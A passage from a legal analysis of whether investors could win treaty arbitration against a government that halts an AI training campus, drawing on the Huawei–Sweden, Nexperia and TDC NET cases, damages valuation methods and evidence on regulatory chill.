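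Necessity also excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, and Article 27 requires the state to comply with the treaty again afterwards. If the lab moved the dangerous model off the campus after 90 days and the government kept the site closed for another 180, necessity could excuse only the first 90 days.

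## The closest technology cases: Huawei in Sweden and Nexperia in the Netherlands

Sweden and the Netherlands have both acted against Chinese-owned technology businesses on security grounds, and both now face treaty disputes as a result. Huawei's claim against Sweden went to a full hearing in late 2024. Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, has threatened to claim about $8 billion from the Netherlands. Neither dispute has led to a known award, so they are better evidence of what investors and governments argue than of what tribunals accept. Both governments worried mainly about who made or owned the technology, while an AI halt could equally be a response to what a model can do.

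### Sweden's ban on Huawei in 5G networks

On 20 October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator admitted four operators to its auction of 5G frequencies, on the condition that they not install equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE in the central functions of the new networks. If they wanted to use existing infrastructure for those functions, they had to remove the two companies' products by 1 January 2025. The licences run until the end of 2045.

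Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) gives the company's account of events. In May 2020 the regulator said publicly that the authorities had not excluded any supplier. On 3 September the security police and the armed forces told one operator that their assessment had not changed, but on 30 September they recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had four days to comment on the recommendation. Huawei says it never saw the reports before the decision and had no chance to respond. It also says the regulator had advised the government in 2019 to set general security rules instead of conditions in individual licences.

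Huawei also challenged the ban in the Swedish courts. A Stockholm court suspended the ban in November 2020, but an appeal court reinstated it five weeks later. Huawei lost on the merits in June 2021 and again on appeal a year later.

In January 2022 Huawei filed a claim at ICSID under Sweden's 1982 treaty with China, which has had a broad arbitration clause since 2004. It argues that Sweden treated it unfairly, expropriated its investment and favoured its Swedish competitor Ericsson, although Ericsson's chief executive criticised the ban. The treaty does not guarantee national treatment, but it requires Sweden to treat Chinese investors no worse than investors from third countries. Huawei relies on that duty to borrow the national treatment guarantee in Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong. Tribunals have generally been more willing to let investors borrow this kind of guarantee than a broader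 arbitration clause. Huawei estimated its lost revenue for 2021 to 2025 alone at SEK 5.2 billion, or about €520 million.

### Sweden's objections

Sweden asked the tribunal to decide two objections before hearing the rest of the case. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), Sweden's first objection was that the treaty does not protect Chinese investors who hold their investments indirectly, as Huawei does by owning its Swedish company through a Dutch one. The tribunal replied that the treaty's text does not appear to require any particular ownership structure.

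Sweden's second objection was that Huawei never had a right to supply 5G networks. The company had not produced its contracts with the operators, and the state controlled the licences. Sweden also argued that the treaty protects only Chinese companies authorised by their own government to invest, and that Huawei had no such authorisation for 5G. The tribunal thought this objection too closely tied to the merits to decide separately. It refused Sweden's request for a separate decision in March 2023, but the ruling was procedural, and Sweden could still win on either objection.

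A government would probably raise something like the second objection against an AI lab. The lab may have staff, equipment and customers in a country without ever having had a right to train a particular model there. Huawei answers that the ban stopped its Swedish company from performing its contracts, which reduced the value of its shares. It also claims for the forced removal of its older 3G and 4G equipment. A lab could likewise rely on its existing contracts and the business the halt interrupted. It would have more trouble claiming for a model it had only planned to train.

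### The European Commission's attempt to take part

In April 2024 the European Commission asked to intervene. Sweden supported the request and Huawei opposed it. In a June 2024 order published by ICSID, the tribunal let the Commission file 20 pages on the EU's 5G security rules but refused it access to the case file and the hearing.

The tribunal declined to hear the Commission on how much freedom EU law gives member states to protect their security, because it considered the deference it owed Sweden a question of international law. It also rejected the Commission attending as an expert on EU law. The Commission was not independent, since it had already said that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks" than other suppliers and had endorsed national bans on them.

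If a government closed a campus after a warning from the Commission's AI Office, a tribunal might take the same approach. The Commission could explain how the AI Act works, but the tribunal would treat it as an interested party. A finding that EU law allowed the halt would not decide the treaty claim.

The hearing took place in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions. As of early December 2026, more than six years after the ban, no award was publicly known.

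### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia makes inexpensive chips that European carmakers need in large numbers, and Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a long-dormant emergency law from 1952. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal analysis published shortly after the government suspended the order, explains that the order let the state block or reverse any decision that might harm Nexperia's future as a European company or Europe's supply of its chips. The order did not transfer ownership or stop production.

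A day later Nexperia, at the initiative of its non-Chinese executives, went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The court went much further than the minister had. It suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in it under an administrator's control.

The table separates the actors. It draws mainly on a client note by the law firm Orrick, *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). For the latest ruling, it uses a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *ST闻泰：荷兰企业法庭裁定公司准许并容忍安世半导体及管理人接洽市场主体* (2026).

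| Date | Who acted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | Dutch government | Took power to veto Nexperia's decisions for a year |
| 4 October 2025 | Chinese government | Banned exports of certain chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| 7 October 2025 | Dutch court | Suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares under administration |
| 15 October 2025 | Wingtech | Gave the Netherlands notice of a treaty dispute |
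| 19 November 2025 | Dutch government | Suspended its order without revoking it |
| 11 February 2026 | Dutch court | Ordered an investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended |
| 11 November 2026 | Dutch court | Ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million |

The notice started a six-month negotiation period, and Wingtech could claim up to $8 billion, according to the Reuters report *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026). The negotiation period ended in April 2026. In May, IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) still said Wingtech intended to begin arbitration. No registered ICSID case is publicly known, so the arbitration has apparently not formally started.

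Wingtech has also sued Nexperia in a Chinese court for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under China's law against foreign sanctions. This suit is separate from the threatened $8 billion claim against the Dutch state. Nexperia has in turn sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports.

### Whose act caused the loss

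International law treats both the minister's order and the court's rulings as acts of the Dutch state, but Wingtech would find it harder to win a claim over the rulings. Tribunals do not normally act as courts of appeal. An investor who complains about its treatment by a court usually has to prove a denial of justice, meaning a serious failure of the legal system as a whole, and normally has to try the available appeals first.

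Wingtech can challenge the minister's order more easily than the court's measures, but the order was in force for only seven weeks, and the court's measures took away most of Wingtech's control. Techzine reports that the lawyer Onno Hennis considers an award of the full amount unlikely, partly because the Netherlands could argue that the court's intervention caused the losses. The Chinese export ban may also have caused some of them, and a tribunal might be reluctant to make the Netherlands pay for losses that Wingtech's own government inflicted.

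Wingtech's best reply would be that the order and the court case were parts of one plan. In June 2025 US officials indicated to the Dutch foreign ministry that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to escape planned US export restrictions. The government prepared its order before those restrictions arrived, and Nexperia went to court the day after the order. A tribunal might consider the losses together if Wingtech could prove that the ministry and the executives coordinated, but the timing alone does not prove this.

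An AI halt could raise the same problem. If a government stopped a campus for 30 days, the tenant left, and a court then put the owner into administration at its lenders' request, the owner would have to show that the original stop caused the collapse. The United States failed to prove such a link in the *ELSI* case.

### Expropriation and control

The Wolters Kluwer analysis accepts that a state can expropriate a company by taking over its management even if production continues, but doubts Wingtech's claim because the minister had not used the new power to block any decision. Chen and Wang (2026), two lawyers in Shanghai, argue for the investor in *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* that the Dutch measures made Wingtech's management rights worthless. However, they attribute the removal of the Chinese management to the government, although it was the court that suspended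 Zhang.

Events since then have made Wingtech's loss of control look more permanent. 刘 and 任 (2026) report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (*海盗嘴脸！荷兰安世向中企“索赔20亿美元*) that the court-appointed administrator wants outside investors to take control of Nexperia's business outside China. Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech calls this plan an expropriation, and its case would be much stronger if the plan went ahead without its consent. But its claim would then depend mainly on what the court and its administrator had done.

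### Fair treatment and moving assets abroad

A claim for unfair treatment looks more promising because the threshold is lower. Chen and Wang say that the Dutch government created an expectation that Wingtech could run the company when it approved the 2019 acquisition. This argument seems weak, since approving a purchase is not a promise never to use emergency powers, and the 1952 Act was already in force when Wingtech bought Nexperia.

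The government's use of the Act is more open to criticism. The Act was written for war, the threat of war and related extraordinary circumstances, so applying it to a dispute about a chipmaker's management stretches its usual meaning. But a state does not breach the fair treatment standard every time it misapplies its own law. The tribunal in *Gavrilović v. Croatia* (2018) required something like a "blatant disregard of the applicable law", and the Wolters Kluwer analysis doubts that the Dutch government went that far.

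Chen and Wang also criticise the Dutch government for consulting Wingtech too little and not trying milder measures. If the evidence showed that the minister acted mainly to satisfy the US government, Wingtech could also argue that the stated concern about chip supplies was a pretext. This may be its strongest argument on fairness, but the Dutch government could answer that US restrictions themselves threatened Nexperia's business and European supplies.

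Wingtech could also rely on the treaty's promise to let investors transfer their capital abroad. The Dutch government wanted to keep machinery and know-how in the country and probably would not have blocked ordinary payments. But the tribunal in *Karkey v. Pakistan* (2017) applied a similar promise to ships that Pakistan had detained, because the treaty counted movable property as an investment. An AI lab could make the same argument if a government forbade it to move its chips or model weights abroad. A tribunal would first have to accept that the weights were part of a protected investment, and might still allow a restriction needed to investigate a danger.

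### An order before the emergency

The China-Netherlands treaty has no security clause, so the Netherlands would have to plead necessity if a tribunal found a breach. The ministry's own explanation of the order would make that defence difficult. On 12 October 2025 it said it wanted to prevent Nexperia's goods from becoming unavailable in an emergency, which suggests that there was no emergency yet. The Act allows the government to act "in preparation for emergency situations", a term the Act does not define.

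The shortages at European carmakers show how much Europe depended on Nexperia, and the government could cite them as proof that the peril was real. But they followed an export ban that China imposed in response to the Dutch order, so they do not show that the danger was already imminent on 30 September. China could also have disrupted supplies whether or not the Dutch government had a veto over Nexperia's decisions, so it is doubtful that the order was the only way to protect those supplies.

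A government that halted an AI system as a precaution would face the same difficulty if it pleaded necessity, although precaution could still help it against a claim of unfair treatment, as in *Windstream*. If an official announced that there was "no emergency, only a precaution" to reassure the public, the statement might weaken the state's plea of necessity.

The Dutch order suggests a less costly precaution than stopping a campus. A government could require the lab to get permission before starting a very large training run or moving a model abroad, while letting other work continue. An expropriation claim would then be weak until the government refused permission, and perhaps afterwards too if the campus could still earn money. A permission requirement would not help if the model was already dangerous. The Goods Availability Act would also be an odd basis for a halt, because it exists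 to keep goods available. It would fit an order to keep chips in the country better than an order to switch them off.

### Denmark's payment for removing Huawei equipment

A national constitution can protect a company more than a treaty does. In 2023 Denmark's cybersecurity authority ordered TDC NET, the country's largest digital infrastructure operator, to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. On 24 June 2026 a high court in Copenhagen ruled that this was an expropriation under the Danish constitution (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei*). It awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million the company had sought.

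The court's main reasons were that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, that the order in practice forced it to replace the whole network, and that the authority had aimed the order specifically at TDC NET. All three could be true of an AI campus that a government had allowed and then closed. Germany's constitutional court was stricter in the nuclear case, where it found no expropriation because the state had not acquired anything for itself.

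TDC NET is a Danish company that had bought the equipment, and the court applied Danish law, so the ruling does not bind a treaty tribunal. It is still useful to investors without a treaty. If Denmark closed the hypothetical campus, neither the Emirati fund nor the US lab could bring a treaty claim, but the fund could argue in a Danish court that an order against one site went beyond ordinary regulation. The government would reply that Huawei's equipment had to be removed because of a possible future threat, while the model on the campus was dangerous in itself. A Danish court might well find that difference important, because states can often destroy dangerous property without compensating the owner.

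### Mexico's cancelled taxi app

The 2026 award that rejected the taxi-app investors' claims against Mexico is somewhat helpful to a government that has to act quickly, but it is less relevant to an AI halt than its subject might suggest. The dispute was about a public-service contract, which nobody had cancelled on safety grounds. Most AI labs have no contract with the government that stops them, so they would claim that the state had interfered with a private business. The state would have to justify that interference with evidence about the model.

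### Dangerous owners and dangerous models

The evidence a government needs depends on its reason for the halt. Sweden's regulator wrote that using Huawei's products could harm national security. Huawei replies that it had no security incident in Sweden in 20 years. Neither statement settles what the Chinese government might one day make the company do, and a tribunal may leave much of that judgment to the state. A tribunal can examine an AI model's abilities more directly, so if a government says a model helps people build weapons, the arbitrators will probably ask for the test results.

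The alternatives also differ. If the owner is the problem, the state can ask for independent directors or local control of sensitive technology, or require a sale. These measures don't make a dangerous model safer, so a government that halts one would have to explain why technical safeguards were not enough.

A halt based on test results would also be easier to defend against a claim of discrimination if the authority tested domestic models the same way. Huawei can point out that Sweden named two Chinese companies and left the market to their competitors. A government might stop a Chinese model both because it helps hackers and because Beijing could obtain users' data. It should document each reason separately, since a tribunal that rejected one might still accept the other.

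The EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act could lead to more disputes about company ownership. If it became law, a Chinese supplier classed by the EU as high-risk could try to bring claims against several member states over the same EU decision, although only 14 member states have broad arbitration clauses in their treaties with China. European operators that had to replace their equipment would more likely go to their national courts, as TDC NET did.

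The Commission's power to have an AI model withdrawn under Article 93 of the AI Act does not depend on where the developer comes from. A Chinese lab could still claim discrimination if the Commission or a member state acted against Chinese models but not against comparable models from other countries.

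## How much a state would have to pay

If a tribunal found that permanently closing the campus had breached a treaty, the Emirati fund could plausibly claim more than €3 billion. The claim for a nine-month halt would be a few hundred million euros. The award could be far lower, because an investor recovers only the losses caused by the unlawful part of a state's conduct, and a government that handles a halt badly may still have been entitled to order one. The basic rules on compensation are settled, but these sums are illustrations that depend heavily on the assumptions.

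### Full reparation

Most investment treaties specify how to calculate compensation for expropriation but not for unfair treatment or discrimination. For those breaches, tribunals apply a general rule of international law called full reparation, as UNCTAD's *Compensation and Damages in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Proceedings* (2024) explains. The rule comes from a 1928 judgment against Poland, which had breached a treaty by taking over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and recreate the situation that would probably have existed without it. A tribunal therefore compares the investor's actual position with the position the investor would probably be in if the state had complied with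 the treaty.

For a lawful expropriation, the state owes the investment's market value just before the taking or its announcement, plus interest. If the state doesn't pay this, many tribunals apply full reparation instead.

Full reparation can exceed the compensation set by the treaty. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), Hungary had taken over an investor's business at Budapest airport. The tribunal valued the business at the date of the award because its value had risen sharply since the taking.

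Full reparation can also come to much less. The International Law Commission, whose articles on state responsibility codify the rule, notes that compensation for breaking a procedural duty should not give the injured party more than it would have had if the state had performed that duty. In *Bilcon v. Canada*, an American family wanted to open a quarry in Nova Scotia, but their company did not get a fair environmental review. They claimed more than $400 million. In 2019 the tribunal awarded $7 million, because they could not show that a fair review would have led to approval. UNCTAD complains that many tribunals award the investment's market value whichever duty the state broke.

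The investor must also take reasonable steps to limit its losses, and a tribunal can reduce the award if the investor contributed to them. The tribunals in the cases over the Russian oil company Yukos cut damages by 25% for this reason. A lab that had ignored its own safety tests might face a similar cut, but the fund that owned the building probably would not.

### Three ways to value an investment

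The most cautious method is to count what the investor spent (the sunk cost). This needs little guesswork, but it leaves out any profit the investment would have made. It also ignores depreciation, so it overvalues ageing equipment. A related method, book value, uses the accounting value of the assets after depreciation.

Market comparison values an asset by the price of similar assets. It works well for shares that trade every day, and reasonably well for data centres, which companies often buy and sell. It would be hard to apply to unfinished AI models, because labs rarely sell them.

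The third method, discounted cash flow (DCF), estimates what the investment would have earned and converts each future year's earnings into today's money:

Value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

CF is the net cash flow in each year (income minus costs), n is the number of years, and r is the discount rate, which reflects both the delay and the risk that the money never arrives. At 12%, €100 due in one year is worth €89 today, and €100 due in 15 years is worth €18.

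A seller normally cares most about the future, so discounted cash flow (DCF) often comes closest to what a buyer would pay. It is also the easiest method to manipulate. The International Law Commission warned that it uses "a wide range of inherently speculative elements", and UNCTAD says that experts can reach extraordinarily different values for the same investment.

### Projects that never earned anything

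Tribunals have traditionally been reluctant to project profits for a business without a record of making any. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), an American company had built a hazardous-waste landfill that the local authorities never let it open. The tribunal refused to estimate future profits and awarded about $16.7 million, based on what the company had spent.

*Tethyan v. Pakistan* is the best-known case on the other side. Tethyan, a joint venture of the mining companies Antofagasta and Barrick Gold, had explored a large copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Balochistan. In 2011 the authorities refused it a mining lease, so it never built the mine. Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019) reports that the company said it had invested over $220 million. In July 2019 an ICSID tribunal awarded it $4.087 billion in damages, more than 18 times that investment.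 Interest and costs brought the total to $5.9 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), the law firm that represented Tethyan.

The tribunal used a variant called "modern DCF". In a traditional DCF, the valuer accounts for most of the risk by raising the discount rate. In the modern version, the valuer reduces each year's expected cash flow to allow for risk, then discounts it at a rate close to that of a safe government bond. The two methods should give similar answers if they treat risk consistently, but in practice they may not. *A new paradigm for damage claim valuation* (Palomino and Duquesne, 2020) reports that the traditional method gave Tethyan's project a negative value.

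A valuation of the AI campus could show the same effect. Suppose the campus would earn €500 million a year for 15 years. At an ordinary discount rate of 12%, it would be worth €3.4 billion. If an expert instead cut each year's earnings by 20% for risk and discounted them at 3%, it would be worth €4.8 billion. The expert would have to cut the earnings by 43% to reach €3.4 billion again. An arbitrator without training in finance might find it hard to say which cut is right.

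BIICL's *Valuation of damages in investment disputes* (2019), a conference report from a British research institute, calls the award controversial and says no earlier tribunal had used the method. A valuation guide on Mondaq (2023) makes the more practical objection that companies buying and selling projects do not seem to use modern DCF much, which is a problem if the aim is to find a market price. The tribunal did, however, examine whether the mine was feasible, including its water supply, security and financing. ICSID's *Tethyan Copper Company Pty Limited v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2019) shows that the tribunal also checked its result against a more conventional calculation and past transactions.

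Tethyan offered to negotiate within days of the award, as Dawn's *TCC open to negotiated settlement with Pakistan* (2019) reports. The dispute ended in a 2022 settlement under which Barrick returned to the project and Antofagasta left with about $900 million.

An AI campus that has been running for two years under a long lease is in a better position than Metalclad or Tethyan, because it has a record of income. A tribunal would probably accept a discounted cash flow (DCF) calculation for it. The US lab's unfinished model looks more like an unbuilt mine, and is arguably harder to value, because geologists can at least measure how much copper is in the ground.

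### What the campus would be worth

In the hypothetical case, the fund spent €4 billion on the campus. Assume that it earns €500 million a year after all costs, would have operated for another 15 years, and is risky enough for a 12% discount rate. Because the yearly sums are equal, the DCF formula becomes shorter:

Value = €500 million × (1 − 1.12⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.12 = €500 million × 6.81 ≈ €3.4 billion

That is the loss from a permanent closure before the fund sells anything. If the fund could resell the chips and other equipment for €600 million, the loss would fall to €2.8 billion.

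A nine-month stop costs €375 million in undiscounted cash flow. The figure could be higher, since the fund would still have to pay for staff, security and its grid connection. If the campus still earned its full 15 years of income, but nine months late, the loss would be only about €280 million. The buildings might well last nine months longer, but the chips would keep losing value while idle.

| Assumptions | Fund's loss |
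| --- | --- |
| Nine-month stop, undiscounted | €375 million |
| Permanent closure, 12% discount rate | €3.4 billion |
| Permanent closure, 15% | €2.9 billion |
| Permanent closure, 20% | €2.3 billion |
| Permanent closure, 12%, with a 50% chance of lawful closure anyway | €1.7 billion |
| Permanent closure, 15%, with a 50% chance of lawful closure anyway | €1.5 billion |
| Permanent closure, 12%, when a lawful rule would have closed the site after three years | €1.2 billion |

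At a 12% discount rate, the campus is worth less than it cost to build. The fund would therefore have reason to argue for sunk cost and the state for DCF, the reverse of the usual positions. The state should win that argument, because full reparation does not cover an investor's overpayment. The fund's expert could reply that 12% is too high. At about 9%, the campus would be worth the €4 billion the fund spent.

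The 50% row assumes that the tribunal reduces the loss in proportion to the probability of lawful closure, as a buyer would when pricing a risky asset. A tribunal could instead ask only whether lawful closure was more likely than not. The fund would then recover €3.4 billion if the probability was 49% and nothing if it was 51%. Reducing the loss in proportion seems fairer when nobody can know what would have happened, but investment tribunals have no settled rule on this. The experts would also have to check whether the 12% rate already includes the risk that regulation closes the site, because halving the result would then count that risk twice.

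Whether the temporary orders were lawful matters less than one might expect. Even if the tribunal excused the first 270 days and condemned only the permanent closure, the campus would still have been worth about €3.3 billion when the closure became permanent.

Interest can matter more. Most investment tribunals award compound interest from the date of the breach, according to UNCTAD, and the rates vary widely. In 2023, one tribunal ordered Spain to pay simple interest at about 1.3%, and another ordered Tanzania to pay compound interest at 10.25%. Over six years, the Spanish rate would add less than €300 million to a €3.4 billion award, while the Tanzanian rate would add about €2.7 billion. UNCITRAL has drafted recommendations to make practice on interest more consistent.

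### Which of the lab's losses count

When a government halts a well-known lab, the lab's worldwide valuation might fall by tens of billions. Most of that loss is unrelated to the lease and equipment that the treaty protects. The lab would have to show what it lost as an investor in the host state, such as rent on space it couldn't use, the fall in its equipment's value, and perhaps the extra cost of computing elsewhere.

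Two cases about corn syrup show that the boundary is open to argument. Mexico had used a tax to keep the sweetener out of soft drinks, and American producers with businesses in Mexico brought claims under NAFTA. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), the tribunal refused to compensate the producers for syrup they would have made in the United States and exported. In *Cargill v. Mexico* (2009), a different tribunal awarded damages for the American parent's lost sales to its Mexican subsidiary, because it considered them inseparable from the subsidiary's business.

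If the lab's campus trained a model that the US parent sold worldwide, the *Archer Daniels Midland* approach would exclude those sales from damages. The lab would cite *Cargill* and argue that training and selling are one business. That argument seems weaker for AI than for syrup, because Cargill's subsidiary existed to sell what the parent made, while a lab can usually train a model in one country as well as another.

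Several investors could also claim for the same money. If the lease obliged the lab to keep paying rent during the halt, the lab would bear the loss, not the fund. If the fund defaulted on its loans, a foreign bank might claim for the unpaid debt while the fund claimed for the full value of the campus. Separate tribunals would hear these claims under separate treaties, and each would need to know what the others had awarded.

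### Chips and share prices that change fast

Quinn Emanuel points out that much of the money spent on a data centre has little alternative use once the equipment is installed. The chips are easier to sell, but only for a short time. If half of the €4 billion went on chips with a useful life of five years, their book value after two years would be €1.2 billion, and that of the whole site would be at most €3.2 billion. Another year in storage would reduce both figures by €400 million. A fund that left its chips unsold while the arbitration ran would probably not recover damages for that later fall in value, because it could have sold them earlier.

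The same problem affects the forecast. A 15-year projection assumes that the fund replaces the chips at least twice. If the fund's expert left out the €200 million a year needed for this, the true cash flow would be €300 million a year, and the campus would be worth €2.0 billion instead of €3.4 billion.

The valuation date could be just as important, because prices for AI businesses can move sharply within months. The fund would argue for the date of the order if the market fell between the order and the award, but would cite *ADC* and ask for the date of the award if the market rose. The Yukos tribunals allowed investors to choose the date that favoured them, at least after an unlawful expropriation. A halt can also push prices down, so a tribunal would have to separate the effect of the order from a general loss of confidence in AI.

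Old sales are a poor guide in such a market. The Canadian mining company Eco Oro based its valuation on the prices of mines sold in 2011 and 2012, which it updated to 2016 with an index of small gold-mining companies. Colombia objected that the index could not show how the prospects of Eco Oro's mine had changed. A valuation based on a data-centre sale from before a serious AI incident would be open to the same objection.

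### Whether a dangerous system has any lawful value

A government could argue that it owes nothing for halting a system too dangerous to run, because it would have stopped the system even if it had followed every rule, and the lab would have lost the same money. The damages award in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* is the strongest authority for this argument.

Eco Oro claimed $696 million in *Eco Oro Minerals Corp. v. Republic of Colombia* (ICSID, 2024). The tribunal had already found that Colombia treated the company unfairly, but that the mining ban was lawful. It reasoned that the company could not recover the mine's lost value, because the lawful ban had destroyed it. The unfair treatment had deprived the company only of the chance to apply for an environmental licence for the part of the concession that the ban left open.

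The tribunal had asked Eco Oro what that chance was worth. The company argued that it would be inappropriate to value it and insisted on the value of the whole project, so the majority had no basis for a figure. The majority also doubted that there was any loss, since Colombia could lawfully have refused the licence. It said it could not estimate the probability "without a crystal ball". Latham & Watkins' *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024), written by Colombia's lawyers, also stresses that the company failed to prove it would have obtained a licence.

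Sunk costs did not help Eco Oro either. It said it had spent $258 million and suggested tripling its costs to reflect the mine's potential. Colombia replied that most of the money had gone into an abandoned plan for an open pit, and that no more than $40 million related to the underground mine at issue. The commentary *Eco Oro v Colombia* reports that the company called the decision "deeply flawed" and thought it contradicted the earlier finding of a breach. One arbitrator dissented. The majority's reasoning still seems sound, because finding that a state treated an investor unfairly does not establish how much the investor lost as a result.

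In an AI case, this reasoning would help a government most if the halt was justified but the procedure was poor. If a proper hearing would have ended the nine-month halt after one month, the fund would be entitled to about eight months' cash flow, or €333 million. The fund might get nothing if the halt would have lasted nine months even with a proper hearing.

For a permanent closure, the argument is weaker. Eco Oro had no licence to mine and no income, while the campus was open and earning rent. A danger in the lab's model also has little bearing on the value of the building. The government would have to show that it could lawfully have closed the whole site, not just stopped one training run. Even the model may keep some value if the lab can run it in another country or make it safe. The next claimant will also have learned from Eco Oro's mistake and will give the tribunal two figures,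 one for the whole investment and a fallback for the lost chance.

### What tribunals usually award

UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) gives figures for claims and awards before interest. The figures leave out a $200 billion claim against Australia and the three Yukos cases, which would distort the averages.

| | 1987–2014 | 2015–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean claim | $744 million | $982 million |
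| Median claim | $136 million | $162 million |
| Mean award | $99 million | $234 million |
| Median award | $15 million | $40 million |

The median award is a better guide to an ordinary case than the mean, which a few huge awards pull up. Investors who won received, on average, about 25% of what they had claimed. That average includes many inflated claims, so a €3.4 billion claim could be worth much more than €850 million if it rests on a careful valuation of an operating campus. A tribunal might accept most of such a valuation.

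Many investors who bring treaty claims get no compensation. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) found that states won 38% of all cases concluded by the end of 2025 and investors won 29%, while 17% were settled and 13% were discontinued. In the remaining 3%, tribunals found a breach but awarded no money, as in *Eco Oro*. HSF Kramer reports that 70% of the cases ICSID tribunals decided in the year to June 2026 ended without damages, up from 51% the year before. ICSID tribunals decide few cases each year, so the increase may not be a trend.

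Awards are larger in industries that make large physical investments. Tienhaara and colleagues cite average awards of $609 million in oil and gas and $527 million in mining between 1990 and 2022. A campus is more like those investments than like a typical software business. An award of €3.4 billion would still be exceptional, since only about one in twenty successful claims has brought more than $1 billion.

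### Crippling compensation

Critics argue that some awards are more than a state can bear, which the legal scholar Martins Paparinskis calls "crippling compensation". In *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms*, Mehranvar (2026) counts 18 public awards above $1 billion and notes that the *Tethyan* award against Pakistan was about the size of the loan the country had just negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. Investors sometimes claim even more than this. According to a 2023 United Nations report, three Australian mining companies sought $37 billion from Congo, nearly three times its annual GDP.

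International law sets no clear limit on compensation in such cases. A 1996 draft of the articles on state responsibility would have barred reparation that deprived a population of its means of subsistence, but the International Law Commission left that rule out of the final version in 2001. UNCTAD suggests that treaties could tie a cap on compensation to the amount invested or the host state's GDP.

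The critics also say that investment tribunals award more than other courts applying the same rule. The Yukos tribunals awarded about $50 billion, while the European Court of Human Rights awarded €1.9 billion over the same events. This gap exaggerates the difference in method, because the court found narrower violations than the tribunals did.

Defenders reply that compensation should depend on what the investor lost, whatever the state's budget. Wöss, San Román and Marboe, in *Note on Damages*, also reject the idea that similar cases should lead to the same award. The facts of such cases can differ greatly, but this does not answer the objection to *Tethyan*, where the choice of method changed the result by billions on the same facts.

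A single AI award would rarely be crippling for a European state. A bill of €3.4 billion is less than 0.1% of Germany's annual GDP. In Estonia, where both the fund and the lab have a treaty, it would be roughly 8%. The greater risk for larger states is many claims over one measure, which Spain faced after it cut its renewable energy subsidies. A national ban on large training runs could affect every big campus at once.

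## Whether the threat of claims deters governments, and how they can limit it

An investment tribunal cannot stop a government from halting an AI system, but the prospect of a large award might deter it. Critics of investment treaties say "regulatory chill" occurs when a government delays, weakens or drops a measure because it fears a claim. The evidence suggests that chill is real but uneven. Claims have contributed to long delays in some countries, but most of the rules that investors challenge survive.

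None of the main studies covers emergency orders. By inference, the threat of a claim is least likely to deter a government in the first days of an AI halt, and more likely to deter it when it decides whether to prolong the halt.

### Dropping, delaying or paying

A government that fears a claim can drop the halt, delay or narrow it, or go ahead and pay if it loses. Going ahead is the easiest to observe, because the order stays in force after the investor files a claim. A delay is visible when other countries adopt the same measure faster, or when ministers admit they are waiting for a case to end.

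As Kelsey (2018) writes in *Regulatory Chill*, "It is notoriously difficult to prove why something has not happened." To prove that a government dropped a halt because of a treaty, a researcher would need something like a draft order and the legal advice that led ministers to abandon it, and governments rarely publish either. Even with those documents, the ministers may also have doubted the evidence, given in to lobbying or worried about jobs, and used the treaty as a convenient excuse.

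### Tobacco packaging in New Zealand

New Zealand's law on plain cigarette packaging is one of the best-documented delays. Australia passed a similar law in November 2011, although Philip Morris had already started its claim. New Zealand's Cabinet decided to follow in February 2013, but said it would "wait and see what happens with Australia's legal cases", according to IAReporter's *First hearing in Philip Morris v Australia arbitration is pushed into 2014*. A parliamentary committee finished its work on the bill in August 2014, but parliament took no further action for almost two years. The bill became law in September 2016 and took effect in March 2018. New Zealand took 53 months to pass the law, according to the University of Otago, compared with 18 in Australia, 20 in France, 22 in Ireland and 35 in the UK.

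Litigation clearly contributed to the delay, since the government said so, but it is uncertain how much of the delay came from investment treaties. Several countries were also challenging Australia's law at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and when New Zealand's ministers approved the bill, they tied its timing to that case. A defeat there would have been harder to accept, because the WTO expects the losing state to change its law. New Zealand's only active BIT was with Hong Kong, and it contained a public health exception. Kelsey adds that the government was already lukewarm about the policy, and that tobacco lobbyists exploited the legal risks.

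The order of events fits several explanations. Ministers revived the plan in November 2015, a month before Philip Morris lost its case against Australia and days after New Zealand and its partners published the text of a Pacific trade agreement that kept tobacco control out of investor arbitration. Parliament passed the law without waiting for the WTO's ruling, but the government adopted the detailed regulations only after news of Australia's WTO victory had leaked.

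South African trade officials interviewed for *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health* said their government had also delayed plain packaging by about two years because of the same cases. The dissertation *Information and risk*, which covers 95 countries from 1973 to 2016, finds that anti-smoking policies under legal challenge spread more slowly than similar unchallenged ones while the cases were running.

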